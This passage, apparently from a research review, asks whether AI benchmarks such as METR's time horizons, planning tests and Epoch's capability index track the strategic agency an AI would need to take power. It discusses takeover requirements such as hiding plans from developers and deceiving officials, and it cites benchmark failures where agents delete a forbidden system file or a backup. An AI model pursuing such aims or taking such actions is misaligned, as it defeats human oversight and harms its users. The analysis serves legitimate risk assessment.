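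In the original data, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. With the January 2026 suite, METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The choice of tasks accounts for part of the acceleration, since the old suite gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The change of suite also raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by more than half.

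By May 2026, METR was running short of tasks that the best models could not do. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite. METR tried to raise this limit with longer tasks in the update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November.

The update's headline figures come from the press. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal and Newsroom America both give the original doubling time as about four months, which would mean that little has changed, but METR's original figure was seven months. The new doubling time, about 110 days, is longer than the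 89 days METR calculated in January for models since 2024. The tasks differ, so this doesn't show that progress has slowed.

If Faisal's figures are right, the one-month horizon that Kwa and colleagues linked to possible catastrophic harm is about two doublings away. The trend would reach it around mid-2027, about two years before Kwa and colleagues' central estimate.

### What the tasks ask of an agent

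Kwa and colleagues themselves list several ways in which METR's tasks differ from real work. A program scores every task, and no task involves other autonomous agents. Few tasks require the agent to use limited resources sparingly, and a single mistake rarely has severe consequences. The environment also rarely changes unless the agent changes it. These differences make the tests cheaper and fairer to run, but most of them leave out something a takeover would require.

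Of the six requirements, the tasks test coherence over time the most. METR observed in 2025 that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills for single steps. If that was the main obstacle, longer horizons reflect progress in staying coherent through a long task. But a week of programming is much shorter than a plan that runs for years, and the tasks don't show whether an agent would keep the same aim after its developers restarted, retrained or replaced it.

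Long tasks also make an agent set some of its own subgoals. An agent debugging a complex system, for example, isn't given a list of faults, so it must decide what to examine next and when to abandon a theory. But METR supplies the goal and the standard of success, so the agent never has to decide whether the project is worth doing or give it up for a better one.

METR limits the time and text available in each run, then checks whether the model's text budget was large enough. This is sensible in a test of programming, because a model that runs out of budget may have been able to do the task. But it also removes most of the scarcity that a strategist has to manage. The agent doesn't have to earn its computing power and has no reason to save any for after the run.

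Feedback on software tasks tends to be quick. A faulty program often produces an error message within seconds, and the agent can change a line and try again. Someone who spends a year cultivating an official gets no automatic signal when the official begins to have doubts.

These tasks give quick feedback, and mistakes on them do little harm. An agent that damages its program can usually repair it, and if it can't, the only consequence is one failed run out of six. Trial and error works well here but would be a terrible habit for an agent hiding from its developers. The tests may therefore underrate a cautious agent that would do well in a dangerous setting and overrate a reckless one that its developers would soon catch, and METR's time horizons don't distinguish between the two.

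The clearest omission is modelling and influencing other people. Kwa points out that most human projects that last months require collaboration, but no task in the suite involves back-and-forth with a person. We therefore can't tell from METR's results whether an agent with a 40-hour horizon is a gifted negotiator or is unable to hold a conversation with a suspicious colleague.

The closest thing to an opponent in these tests is the scoring program, which agents sometimes cheat. Correcting the scores of those runs makes the time horizon a better measure of software skill. But it also excludes some behaviour relevant to takeover arguments, because finding and exploiting a weakness in the rules is a small part of what a strategist does.

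### Whether messier work follows the same trend

METR uses "messiness" for features of real work that its tasks mostly lack, such as unclear goals, changing conditions and mistakes with serious consequences. Much of the criticism of its chart is that results on tidy tasks are a poor guide to performance on messy ones. Witkin objects that researchers, engineers and business people share the chart with the suggestion that AI models may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, although it shows progress on software tasks.

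The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, writing with Ernest Davis, makes the more basic objection that ranking tasks for AI systems by how long they take people is arbitrary. The systems fail at some tasks that take people seconds and succeed at others that take hours, so no single length of time marks the limit of what a model can do.

METR's evidence against the first criticism comes from its own tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features of messiness. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, but their success rate rose about as fast on those as on the tidier ones. If real work follows the same pattern, agents will reach each level of ability later on messy work but improve at about the same rate. METR's comparison of different fields also supports this, since it found similar exponential trends at very different levels.

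The delay depends on the size of the gap and how fast time horizons grow. Time horizons for software are 40 to 100 times longer than those for visual computer use, a gap of five to seven doublings. Visual computer use would be three to four years behind software if horizons double every seven months, but at most two years behind if they double every 3.6 months. A similar gap for strategic agency would therefore give people less time than its size suggests, and less still each time the trend speeds up. METR has not measured a horizon for strategic agency, so the gap could be much larger or smaller.

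The similar trend on tidier and messier tasks is good evidence that agents aren't improving only on the tidiest exercises. However, the tasks cover a narrow range of messiness. None in the original suite had more than 8 of the 16 messy features, and Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would have at least 9. Seizing power from people who are trying to prevent it would presumably have more. The comparison also can't show the effect of opponents, because none of the tasks include them.

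A program can check even METR's messier tasks, so developers can train models on similar ones. That alone might explain why models improved at similar rates on the messier and less messy tasks, and they might have improved more slowly on work that no program can check. A better test of Witkin's objection would compare how quickly models improve on checkable and uncheckable tasks over several years, using the same models and human judges for both.

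Marcus's complaint is weak for METR's software tasks, where the time a task takes people predicts agents' success well, but it is stronger elsewhere. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks in which agents operate a computer as a person would, compares which tasks people and agents find hard. Of the tasks that people find hard, 76.3% were also hard for agents, but so were 44.4% of the tasks that people find easy. Short, routine tasks remained difficult when the agent had to time its actions closely or check its work against the screen.

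Other attempts to apply the method outside METR's suite have had mixed results. METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian cite work by Mertens and colleagues that found human time to be a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Kwa would have expected the price to reflect the hours an engineer needs, and he says he still can't explain the result.

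The time-horizon method would probably be difficult to apply to strategic work. Much of a negotiation is spent waiting for other people to decide, so a year-long negotiation may demand no more skill than a week-long one. An agent might also handle a year of correspondence with a friendly supplier and then fail in a five-minute call with a suspicious one. Before researchers could assign an AI system a "strategic time horizon", they would have to show that the time a strategic task takes humans predicts whether an AI system will succeed at it.

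### Whether equal ratios are equal steps in difficulty

METR's chart usually appears on a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios look like equal steps. In METR's formula, difficulty rises in a straight line with log₂ t. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a curve that can be steep in some places and flat in others but never falls, and found that a rise from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The more elaborate of their two models also allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty and related tasks to resemble one another.

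A flexible curve can fit chance patterns in the data, so Nguyen and Fithian tested each model on results not used to fit it. They divided the suite's 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and used it to predict the fifth. Both models did better than a straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. The straight-line version they chose for this comparison did better than METR's original on 11 of the 12. Much of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of these systems' horizons moved outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

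The cause is that the curve is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small gain in ability moves a model's horizon across that whole range. A system with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon succeed at nearly the same rate on tasks of any given length, but the second appears almost four times as capable on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's chart almost exactly. They explain the match by suggesting that METR's method may in effect measure ability at this set of tasks and then express it in human time, a unit that does not quite fit. If so, the chart would still be a good record of progress in software, but phrases such as "ten times longer" would mean less than they seem to.

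*general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that such charts can't show how much better one model is than another. A higher score is a reason to think a model is better, but a small increase in score could accompany a large increase in capability, or the reverse. For an achievement such as a scientific breakthrough, any success rate above zero would already be transformative. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is a measured example of this problem.

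Fitting a straight line or a flexible curve does not show whether the tasks are the right ones. Nguyen and Fithian list five questions that need answers for a measure of this kind. The first is whether success on the tasks means that an AI system is capable in the intended sense. They assume favourable answers to the first three and study only the last two, which are how well human time predicts difficulty and whether equal steps on the scale are comparable. Even with perfect answers to both, METR's scale would measure only software skill.

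The scale is also least certain for the long tasks that matter most to takeover arguments. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect the straight line to continue beyond the January suite's longest tasks, which take about 30 hours. If the curve is flat between a week and a month, AI systems could reach the one-month horizon with hardly any new ability. If it is steep, they could improve for years and still appear stuck at a few weeks.

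## Tests that separate planning from execution

A model's time horizon can grow because the model chooses better plans or because it makes fewer mistakes in carrying them out. METR's tasks require both planning and execution, and its scores don't separate the two. The difference matters a lot for takeover arguments, because strategic agency depends on working out what to do, and a model can make fewer mistakes without getting better at that.

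### How fewer slips lengthen a horizon

Suppose a task has *n* steps, an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The agent then finishes with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.5 and solving for *n* gives the 50% horizon in steps:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

With a per-step accuracy of *p* = 0.99, the horizon is about 69 steps, and with *p* = 0.999 it is about 693. Cutting errors to a tenth makes the horizon ten times as long, and the calculation doesn't involve planning at all. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy also lengthens the horizon about tenfold, but that is a gain of nine percentage points instead of 0.9. On a test of single steps, the gain from 99% to 99.9% would look like stagnation. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic to argue that METR's exponential trend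 is compatible with ever smaller gains per step, because a model that is already accurate can double its horizon by halving its error rate.

The model can also include planning. If the agent starts with a workable plan with probability *q*, it finishes with probability qpⁿ. With *q* = 0.8, the 50% horizon is about 47 steps at 99% per-step accuracy and 470 at 99.9%, which is still a tenfold gain. With *q* = 0.4, the agent succeeds at most 40% of the time, even if it executes every step correctly. Better execution can therefore lengthen the 50% horizon many times over, but only on tasks that the agent already plans correctly more than half the time.

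Real tasks depart from these assumptions. Many errors can be repaired, and an agent that is 99% accurate but fixes nine out of ten of its errors has the same horizon as one that is 99.9% accurate and fixes none. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs and found that later agents adapted to mistakes much better than an early GPT-4 agent, which tended to repeat actions that had not worked. Some of the growth in METR's horizons probably comes from agents getting better at repairing their errors. Steps also depend on one another, so a mistake in the first hour can make every later step harder. An agent with the wrong plan may fail even if it carries out each step perfectly.

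### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data, measuring task length in minutes of human time instead of steps. His model assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent still on track is equally likely to fail in each successive minute of the task. Its success rate then declines exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

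Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and a 99% horizon about one seventieth as long. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%. Ord considered that ratio, about a quarter, close enough given the noise. Kwa and colleagues find 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across AI models, which fits his prediction less well.

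Ord took the rough fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents recover badly from mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but they achieved over 20%. People may be better at correcting their errors, but Ord pointed out that a mixture of strong and weak testers could produce the same pattern.

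In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter, *k*, for how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is lower and rises if *k* is higher. The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout the task, but *k* hardly changed. If this is right, an agent that gets through the early part of a long task becomes more likely to get through each further hour.

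*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve of success against task length can't support that conclusion, because it mixes easy tasks with hard ones. An agent with a half-life of ten minutes on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half would succeed on about 47% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks. A single constant hazard that matched the one-hour result would predict only about 22% for the two-hour tasks. The agent seems to become less likely to fail as it goes on, but its hazard on each task never changes. It fails almost all the hard tasks within the first hour, so nearly all the failures after that come from the easy ones, where the hazard is low.

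Repeated runs give some evidence of whether the hazard changes over the course of a task. If it is constant, completing 30 minutes of a task twice is as hard as completing 60 minutes of it once, but if it rises, completing the short version twice is easier. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's records of repeated runs, and none of the main analyses clearly showed a falling hazard. In METR's original data, runs from separate batches suggested a rising hazard for all five leading models. In the newer data, three of the five leading models with suitable runs showed the same pattern, but when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten leading models clearly did.

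A rising hazard could mean that errors compound, or that tasks get harder for AI systems faster than they get longer for people. Zhao assumes, among other things, that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which METR's data cannot confirm. Ord's half-life is still a useful rule of thumb, but the fit of his curve is no longer good evidence about how agents fail.

The choice of curve matters most at very high success rates. According to Ord, the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long.

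### Giving the model the plan

Sinha and colleagues also tested execution by itself. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with integers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Because the researchers supplied both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), the model only had to carry out the steps.

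All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but larger models lasted for many more turns than smaller ones. Even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. If its error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5% per turn, far higher than its error rate on the first turn, so the model became less accurate as it went on.

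Either the growing length of the conversation or the model's own earlier errors might explain the decline. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the conversation to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. With an error-free record, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100, but they did worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. Much of a language model's training consists of predicting how a text is likely to continue, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

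Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did not have this problem. Qwen3 models in their reasoning mode were as accurate after an entirely wrong record as after a correct one, possibly because their written reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Hiding earlier turns helped models that don't reason this way. But an agent that has to tell a contractor the same story for twenty months couldn't hide them, because it needs to know what it has already told him.

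Reasoning also let models carry out more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with an 80% success rate, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would be about 99.99% accurate per step and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 99.8%, a difference most short tests would miss.

The models were from 2025, and a calculator would do this task better. Sinha and colleagues regard success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, since real tasks offer many possible actions and often several good plans. Still, every model received the plan, so the experiment shows that one model can have a much longer horizon than another without planning better.

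This also means a short horizon can hide good planning. An agent with a sound 690-step plan would complete it about once in a thousand attempts at 99% accuracy per step, and about half the time at 99.9%. If models already plan better than they execute, a modest gain in reliability could make them effective over long projects quite suddenly.

### Tests of the plan itself

In other tests, the solver only has to produce a plan. A classical planning problem specifies a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, each with its conditions and effects. The solver must find a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. In Blocksworld, one such problem, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time and can't move a block that has another on top of it. A program can check any proposed plan by working through it step by step.

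PlanBench is a collection of such problems for testing language models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa 2025) cites a series of influential earlier studies that found language models unreliable even on simple planning problems. In its comparison of model generations, GPT-3.5 solved nothing. But on 360 new problems in the style of the most recent International Planning Competition, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planning program solved 234. The model did worse when meaningless names replaced the ordinary words in the problems, so it had relied partly on what the words mean, but it still kept up with the best conventional programs.

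Results on PlanBench itself are also high, though uneven. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved an average of 97% of the problems in four PlanBench datasets without help. GPT-5.4 did much worse by itself, but solved every problem in three of the four within a pipeline that uses PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 succeeded without such help on 42.3%, 64.2% and 6.2% of problems in three domains. These studies used different models and problems, but differences this large mean that a good score on one kind of puzzle does not guarantee a good score on another.

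TravelPlanner is closer to everyday work. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) describes a task in which an agent searches for flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, then plans a trip of three to seven days in up to three cities. The trip has to meet explicit requirements, such as a budget, and commonsense ones, such as not repeating meals. A plan passes only if it meets every constraint, so small failure rates compound as they do in the formula for steps. In *ATLAS* (2025), a standard agent design met 78% of the individual commonsense constraints, but only 26% of its plans met all the commonsense ones, and 22.7% passed overall.

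*TriFlow* (2025) divided the work into stages and reached a 91.1% pass rate on TravelPlanner's 180 validation tasks with GPT-4o, already an old model by then. Much of the early difficulty therefore seems to have come from how developers organised the agent's work. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, often finds that the same model completes longer tasks with better software around it, so a low score may reflect the software more than the model's ability to plan.

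Newer travel tests are harder. In *TREK* (2026), GPT-5.6 produced a fully satisfactory plan for 46.2% of 533 solvable requests. Its plans were free of invented facts in 94.9% of cases and physically possible in 86.3%, but they met all the traveller's stated and implied needs in only 50.7%. This last score partly reflects difficulty understanding the traveller, but a plan also fails to meet those needs if the agent forgets one of the cities.

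None of these tests has an opponent. No one in Blocksworld moves the blocks back, and no hotel in TravelPlanner raises its price in response to the traveller's budget. The tests also supply the goal, and the solver knows the rules or can look them up, whereas an agent trying to win over a government has to discover what officials will accept, partly through failed attempts. The conventional program that solved 234 of Corrêa's problems plans about as well as a leading language model, but it can't choose a goal or deceive anyone, and nobody considers it a takeover risk. A language model combines planning with knowledge of people, which might make it far more dangerous, but a planning score doesn't measure that combination.

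### How agents fail when tasks get longer

Two studies from 2026 examine the failures themselves. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics. In more than 3,100 runs with versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4, success rates held up or declined gradually at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few added subtasks in web browsing, and after more in databases and operating systems. With a constant hazard, meaning the same risk of failure at every step, success rates would instead fall most at the start. However, Wang and colleagues lengthened some tasks by joining independent ones, and METR would not count the result as a longer task.

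A language model then sorted the failures into seven categories. On a sample of 40 runs, it agreed well with a human expert, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Two experts agreed with each other somewhat less (0.61). Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer, and that larger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

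Their evidence on planning is weaker than this suggests. They attribute 72.5% of failures to what happens during a run, but that figure combines planning errors with misread instructions, problems in the environment and earlier mistakes that accumulated. Their "planning error" category also includes cases where an agent has a suitable plan but issues a faulty command, which Sinha and colleagues would call an execution error.

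*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested 17 models, none of them Anthropic's, on 46 tasks to complete from a computer's command line, such as reproducing an experiment or repairing a data pipeline. Each run had a limit of 90 minutes, and a program gave partial credit. The best model, xAI's Grok 4.5, earned at least 95% of the credit on 28.3% of the tasks and full credit on 19.6%. The averages for all the models were 6.4% and 3.2%. The researchers adjusted the tasks until they were challenging for DeepSeek V4 Pro within the time limit, so the low scores partly reflect how the tasks were chosen.

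In 79% of the failed runs, the agent was still working when time ran out, usually with most of the task unfinished. In another 19%, it stopped too early on its own. Li and colleagues conclude that agents can often string together many correct actions but can't budget a long task well enough to finish it. That is plausible, but an agent may run out of time because it chose a wasteful plan, repeated unnecessary checks or just generated text slowly, and the time limit doesn't distinguish between these causes.

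Individual cases are easier to classify than the totals:

| Failure | Example | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A simulated robot tries to stack blocks before clearing the space for them | Wang and colleagues |
| Memory | A user forbids changes to sensitive system files, and the agent later deletes one | Wang and colleagues |
| Checking | A command fails, and the agent continues as if it had worked | Wang and colleagues |
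| Stopping | Seven models leave the same task 80–87% complete with about 20 minutes remaining | Li and colleagues |

Only the robot's mistake is clearly a failure to plan. In the memory example, the agent still had the instruction in its available text, so a model that could read more text would not necessarily have done better. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing the number of steps a task needs with the amount of text a model can read at once or the information a system keeps between sessions. A developer might increase the amount of text a model can read, or improve what the system keeps, without making the agent a better planner.

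### Evidence on the six requirements

Of the six requirements for strategic agency, these designs give the clearest evidence on staying coherent. Sinha and colleagues can tell whether a model loses track because the record is long or because it contains errors, which METR's scores can't show. But in their longest test, the model adds numbers, and nothing pressures it to change its aim. An agent with a secret plan would have to stick to the plan while people questioned the agent and gave it reasons to change course.

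Planning puzzles test whether a model can find intermediate steps towards a goal. The model chooses from actions the problem allows, so success doesn't show that it would think of others, such as renting a server through a contractor. TravelPlanner's budgets and Li and colleagues' time limit also require an agent to ration its resources, but not to acquire more. Simulated businesses are better suited to testing whether it can do that.

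Li and colleagues hid most of their checks, so agents that had fixed every visible fault still had to look for others and judge, with unclear feedback, when they were done. Agents often overestimated how much they had finished, and some stopped too early. This misjudgement would be a serious weakness in a long plan whose results take months to appear.

Agents also make irreversible errors even when no one opposes them. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent moving a database deletes the backup before the transfer is complete, and cannot recover when the transfer fails. An opponent would look for such errors and try to cause more of them, so these tests probably understate the risk to an agent that has enemies.

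Evidence is scarcest on how well agents model and influence others. *TREK* tests whether an agent understands what a traveller wants, but the traveller has no reason to mislead the agent and doesn't need persuading.

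## Whether different abilities rise together

The tests described so far barely measure an agent's ability to influence people. A programming benchmark could still be good evidence about that ability if models that score high on it are nearly always good at influencing people too. Scores on very different benchmarks do rise together, which is the best argument for using a narrow test as evidence of broad agency.

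### How one number can summarise many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A few scores can therefore predict many others. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a method that predicts a new model's results from five of its scores, using only data from before the model's release. Its median error across 27 models was 4.83 points.

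The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) compresses this pattern into one number per model. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of component benchmarks as 41. Old benchmarks are too easy for new models and new benchmarks too hard for old ones, so Epoch links them through models that have taken both. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* resembles METR's:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

*C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. For example, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles) both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their α values are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%.

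Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, choosing the values that best reproduce the scores it has. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so the method doesn't assume the steady rise that the index shows over time. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch treats the scale as linear, so in theory a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the modelling assumptions determine the size of the steps, as they do with IQ.

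The index also assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, accept that this isn't true and say they made the assumption for simplicity. Their capability score, based on 38 benchmarks, still predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizon well. It accounted for 85% of the variation between models (R² = 0.85), compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

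When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months. Epoch AI puts the gain since September 2024 at 14 points a year, which implies a doubling every 4.3 months. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam cites the same rule of thumb for the 80% horizon, but critically, because horizons extrapolated from it far exceed those he calculates from company records.

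An index made mostly of exams, puzzles and programming exercises thus tracks the length of software task that an agent can complete, and it might also track strategic agency. None of the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used mainly tests negotiating with other agents, deceiving them or competing against them, so the correlations can't show whether those abilities rise with the index. The ranking of models does change on Vending-Bench, a simulated business.

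### Where agentic tests depart from the general score

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains after the general score. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variance between models, then the one that explains the most of what is left, and so on. The first component explained about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and were largest for science questions, programming and a mock mathematics contest, so Epoch reads it as general capability.

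The next component separated agentic tests from vision and very hard mathematics:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Simulated office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |
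| VPCT | Predicting simple physics from images | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why it is called "Claudiness". GPT-5 was among the bottom five, along with versions of the much weaker GPT-4o. A model can therefore have a very high general score without an equally large advantage on these agentic tests, which are closer to strategic agency than an exam is.

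However, two other tests that require many actions, SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) and Balrog (playing games), were among the more heavily weighted tests in the general component. The Claudiness component was also only borderline significant, and Epoch had to fill gaps in the data with estimates from similar models. The analysis gives reason to doubt that one number captures agentic skill, but it doesn't establish that all agentic tests share a separate ability.

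Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested the same doubt with newer data. He used 12 benchmarks, including four economic ones, which imitate paid professional work or require an agent to use tools over many steps. On the 96 model configurations that had taken all 12, his rule for counting factors (underlying abilities that would explain the correlations) gave only one, and the four economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Yet when he hid an economic benchmark and predicted it from the others, using three factors gave better predictions than using one. The advantage was modest and disappeared with some prediction methods, but it also appeared when he predicted the eight other benchmarks. A single score therefore leaves out some useful information, and not only about economic work.

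Zhu left the other three economic benchmarks in the data when he predicted the fourth. He notes that withholding all four would be a stricter test. It would also better match the takeover question, because nobody has a second test of strategic agency to help predict the first.

Epoch offers two explanations for the large general component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and developers fund work on many abilities because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic programming did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised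 training environments is stronger evidence, although such training might also generalise well.

If different abilities rise together for deep reasons, better programming would bring better strategy even if nobody wanted it. If the link instead depends on training choices, strategic agency would grow where developers trained it, perhaps because companies were buying AI negotiators and managers. In that case, what developers train their models to do might be a better warning of takeover risk than a software benchmark.

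### Levels and growth rates in different domains

Abilities can also rise together by improving at the same rate, even if one is far behind. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks to find out whether METR's software trend was unusual. Horizons on science questions, mathematics contests and programming were all roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons on visual computer use were far shorter, about two years behind, but grew at a similar rate.

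Growth rates differed between domains. The horizon doubled about every three months on a mock mathematics contest, but about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving system. Over five years, those rates would multiply the mathematics horizon by about a million and the self-driving horizon by eight. An ability that improved at the self-driving rate would fall further behind software every year, even though both were growing exponentially.

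METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential. This makes it less likely that its software results are an accident of the tasks it chose. The finding is weaker evidence about strategic agency, because all the domains except self-driving came from benchmarks, which may share the bias of METR's own suite towards areas where progress was expected. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these tests mostly leave out. METR had suitable data for only one domain with short horizons, visual computer use, so the comparison can't show whether weak abilities usually catch up.

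The estimates are also rough. Where a benchmark published only overall scores, METR assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as it does on METR's own tasks. For the mock contest, it assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. Each trend includes only the models that set a new record in that domain. Different models could set the records in two domains that show the same trend, so matching trends don't prove that a single system has both abilities.

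### The shared trend

A more general problem with correlations across models is that nearly everything about AI models improves with time. Suppose that four companies each release a model every year from 2024 to 2026. They train their models on chess and Welsh translation, with separate data, and progress in one does not improve the other. In 2024, each model scores 20 or 30 on chess and 20 or 30 on Welsh, with one model for each of the four combinations. The same pattern holds in 2025 with scores of 40 or 50, and in 2026 with scores of 60 or 70.

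Across all 12 models, chess and Welsh scores have a correlation of 0.91. Among the four models from any one year, the correlation is zero, so comparing the chess scores of two 2026 models wouldn't help predict which is better at Welsh. Chess scores predict Welsh scores from one year to the next, but only while companies keep working on both. If they stopped working on Welsh in 2027, chess scores would keep rising but would no longer predict Welsh scores.

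The real trend is about as strong as the one in this example. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a capability scale that closely follows the ECI has a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date across 757 models. Epoch gives METR's horizons as an example of the resulting problem, since they cover models from 2019 to late 2025, and models that far apart rank in a similar order on almost any benchmark. The R² of 0.85 between capability scores and horizons is therefore less impressive than it looks. In the same comparison, SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark from August 2024, predicted METR's software horizons worse than guessing the average. With so few models, that could be chance, but it could also be because much of the usual agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones.

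A better test compares models of the same date, or removes the effect of date statistically. Zhu removed it by subtracting from each score the part that release date predicts. In a three-factor analysis, this lowered the largest factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. Release date therefore explains part of the general factor, but models that do better than their date predicts at one thing still tend to do so at others. This is the best evidence here that abilities rise together. The method may understate the connection, because newer models are better trained and subtracting the effect of date also removes some of that real progress.

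Model size could make different abilities rise together even if none of them helps another, since a larger model may learn more chess and more Welsh. Zhu cites work by Kearns in which removing the effect of model size lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48.

The correlation between abilities may also be weakening. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compared models within shorter periods on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The average correlation was 0.90 among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 0.43 among four models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. Four models are too few to confirm a change, as Krakauer acknowledges. Leading models were also close to full marks on some of these tests by then, which left little variation to correlate.

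Researchers could distinguish the deep world from the contingent one more directly by training a model on only one ability and seeing which other scores rise. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) studied agents trained by reinforcement learning in a few environments and then tested in others. Performance in new domains held up better when the training environments gave the agent richer information and required more complex planning. Making the model reason step by step during training also helped preserve its wider abilities. Abilities can therefore transfer between agentic tasks, but this depends on how developers train the model.

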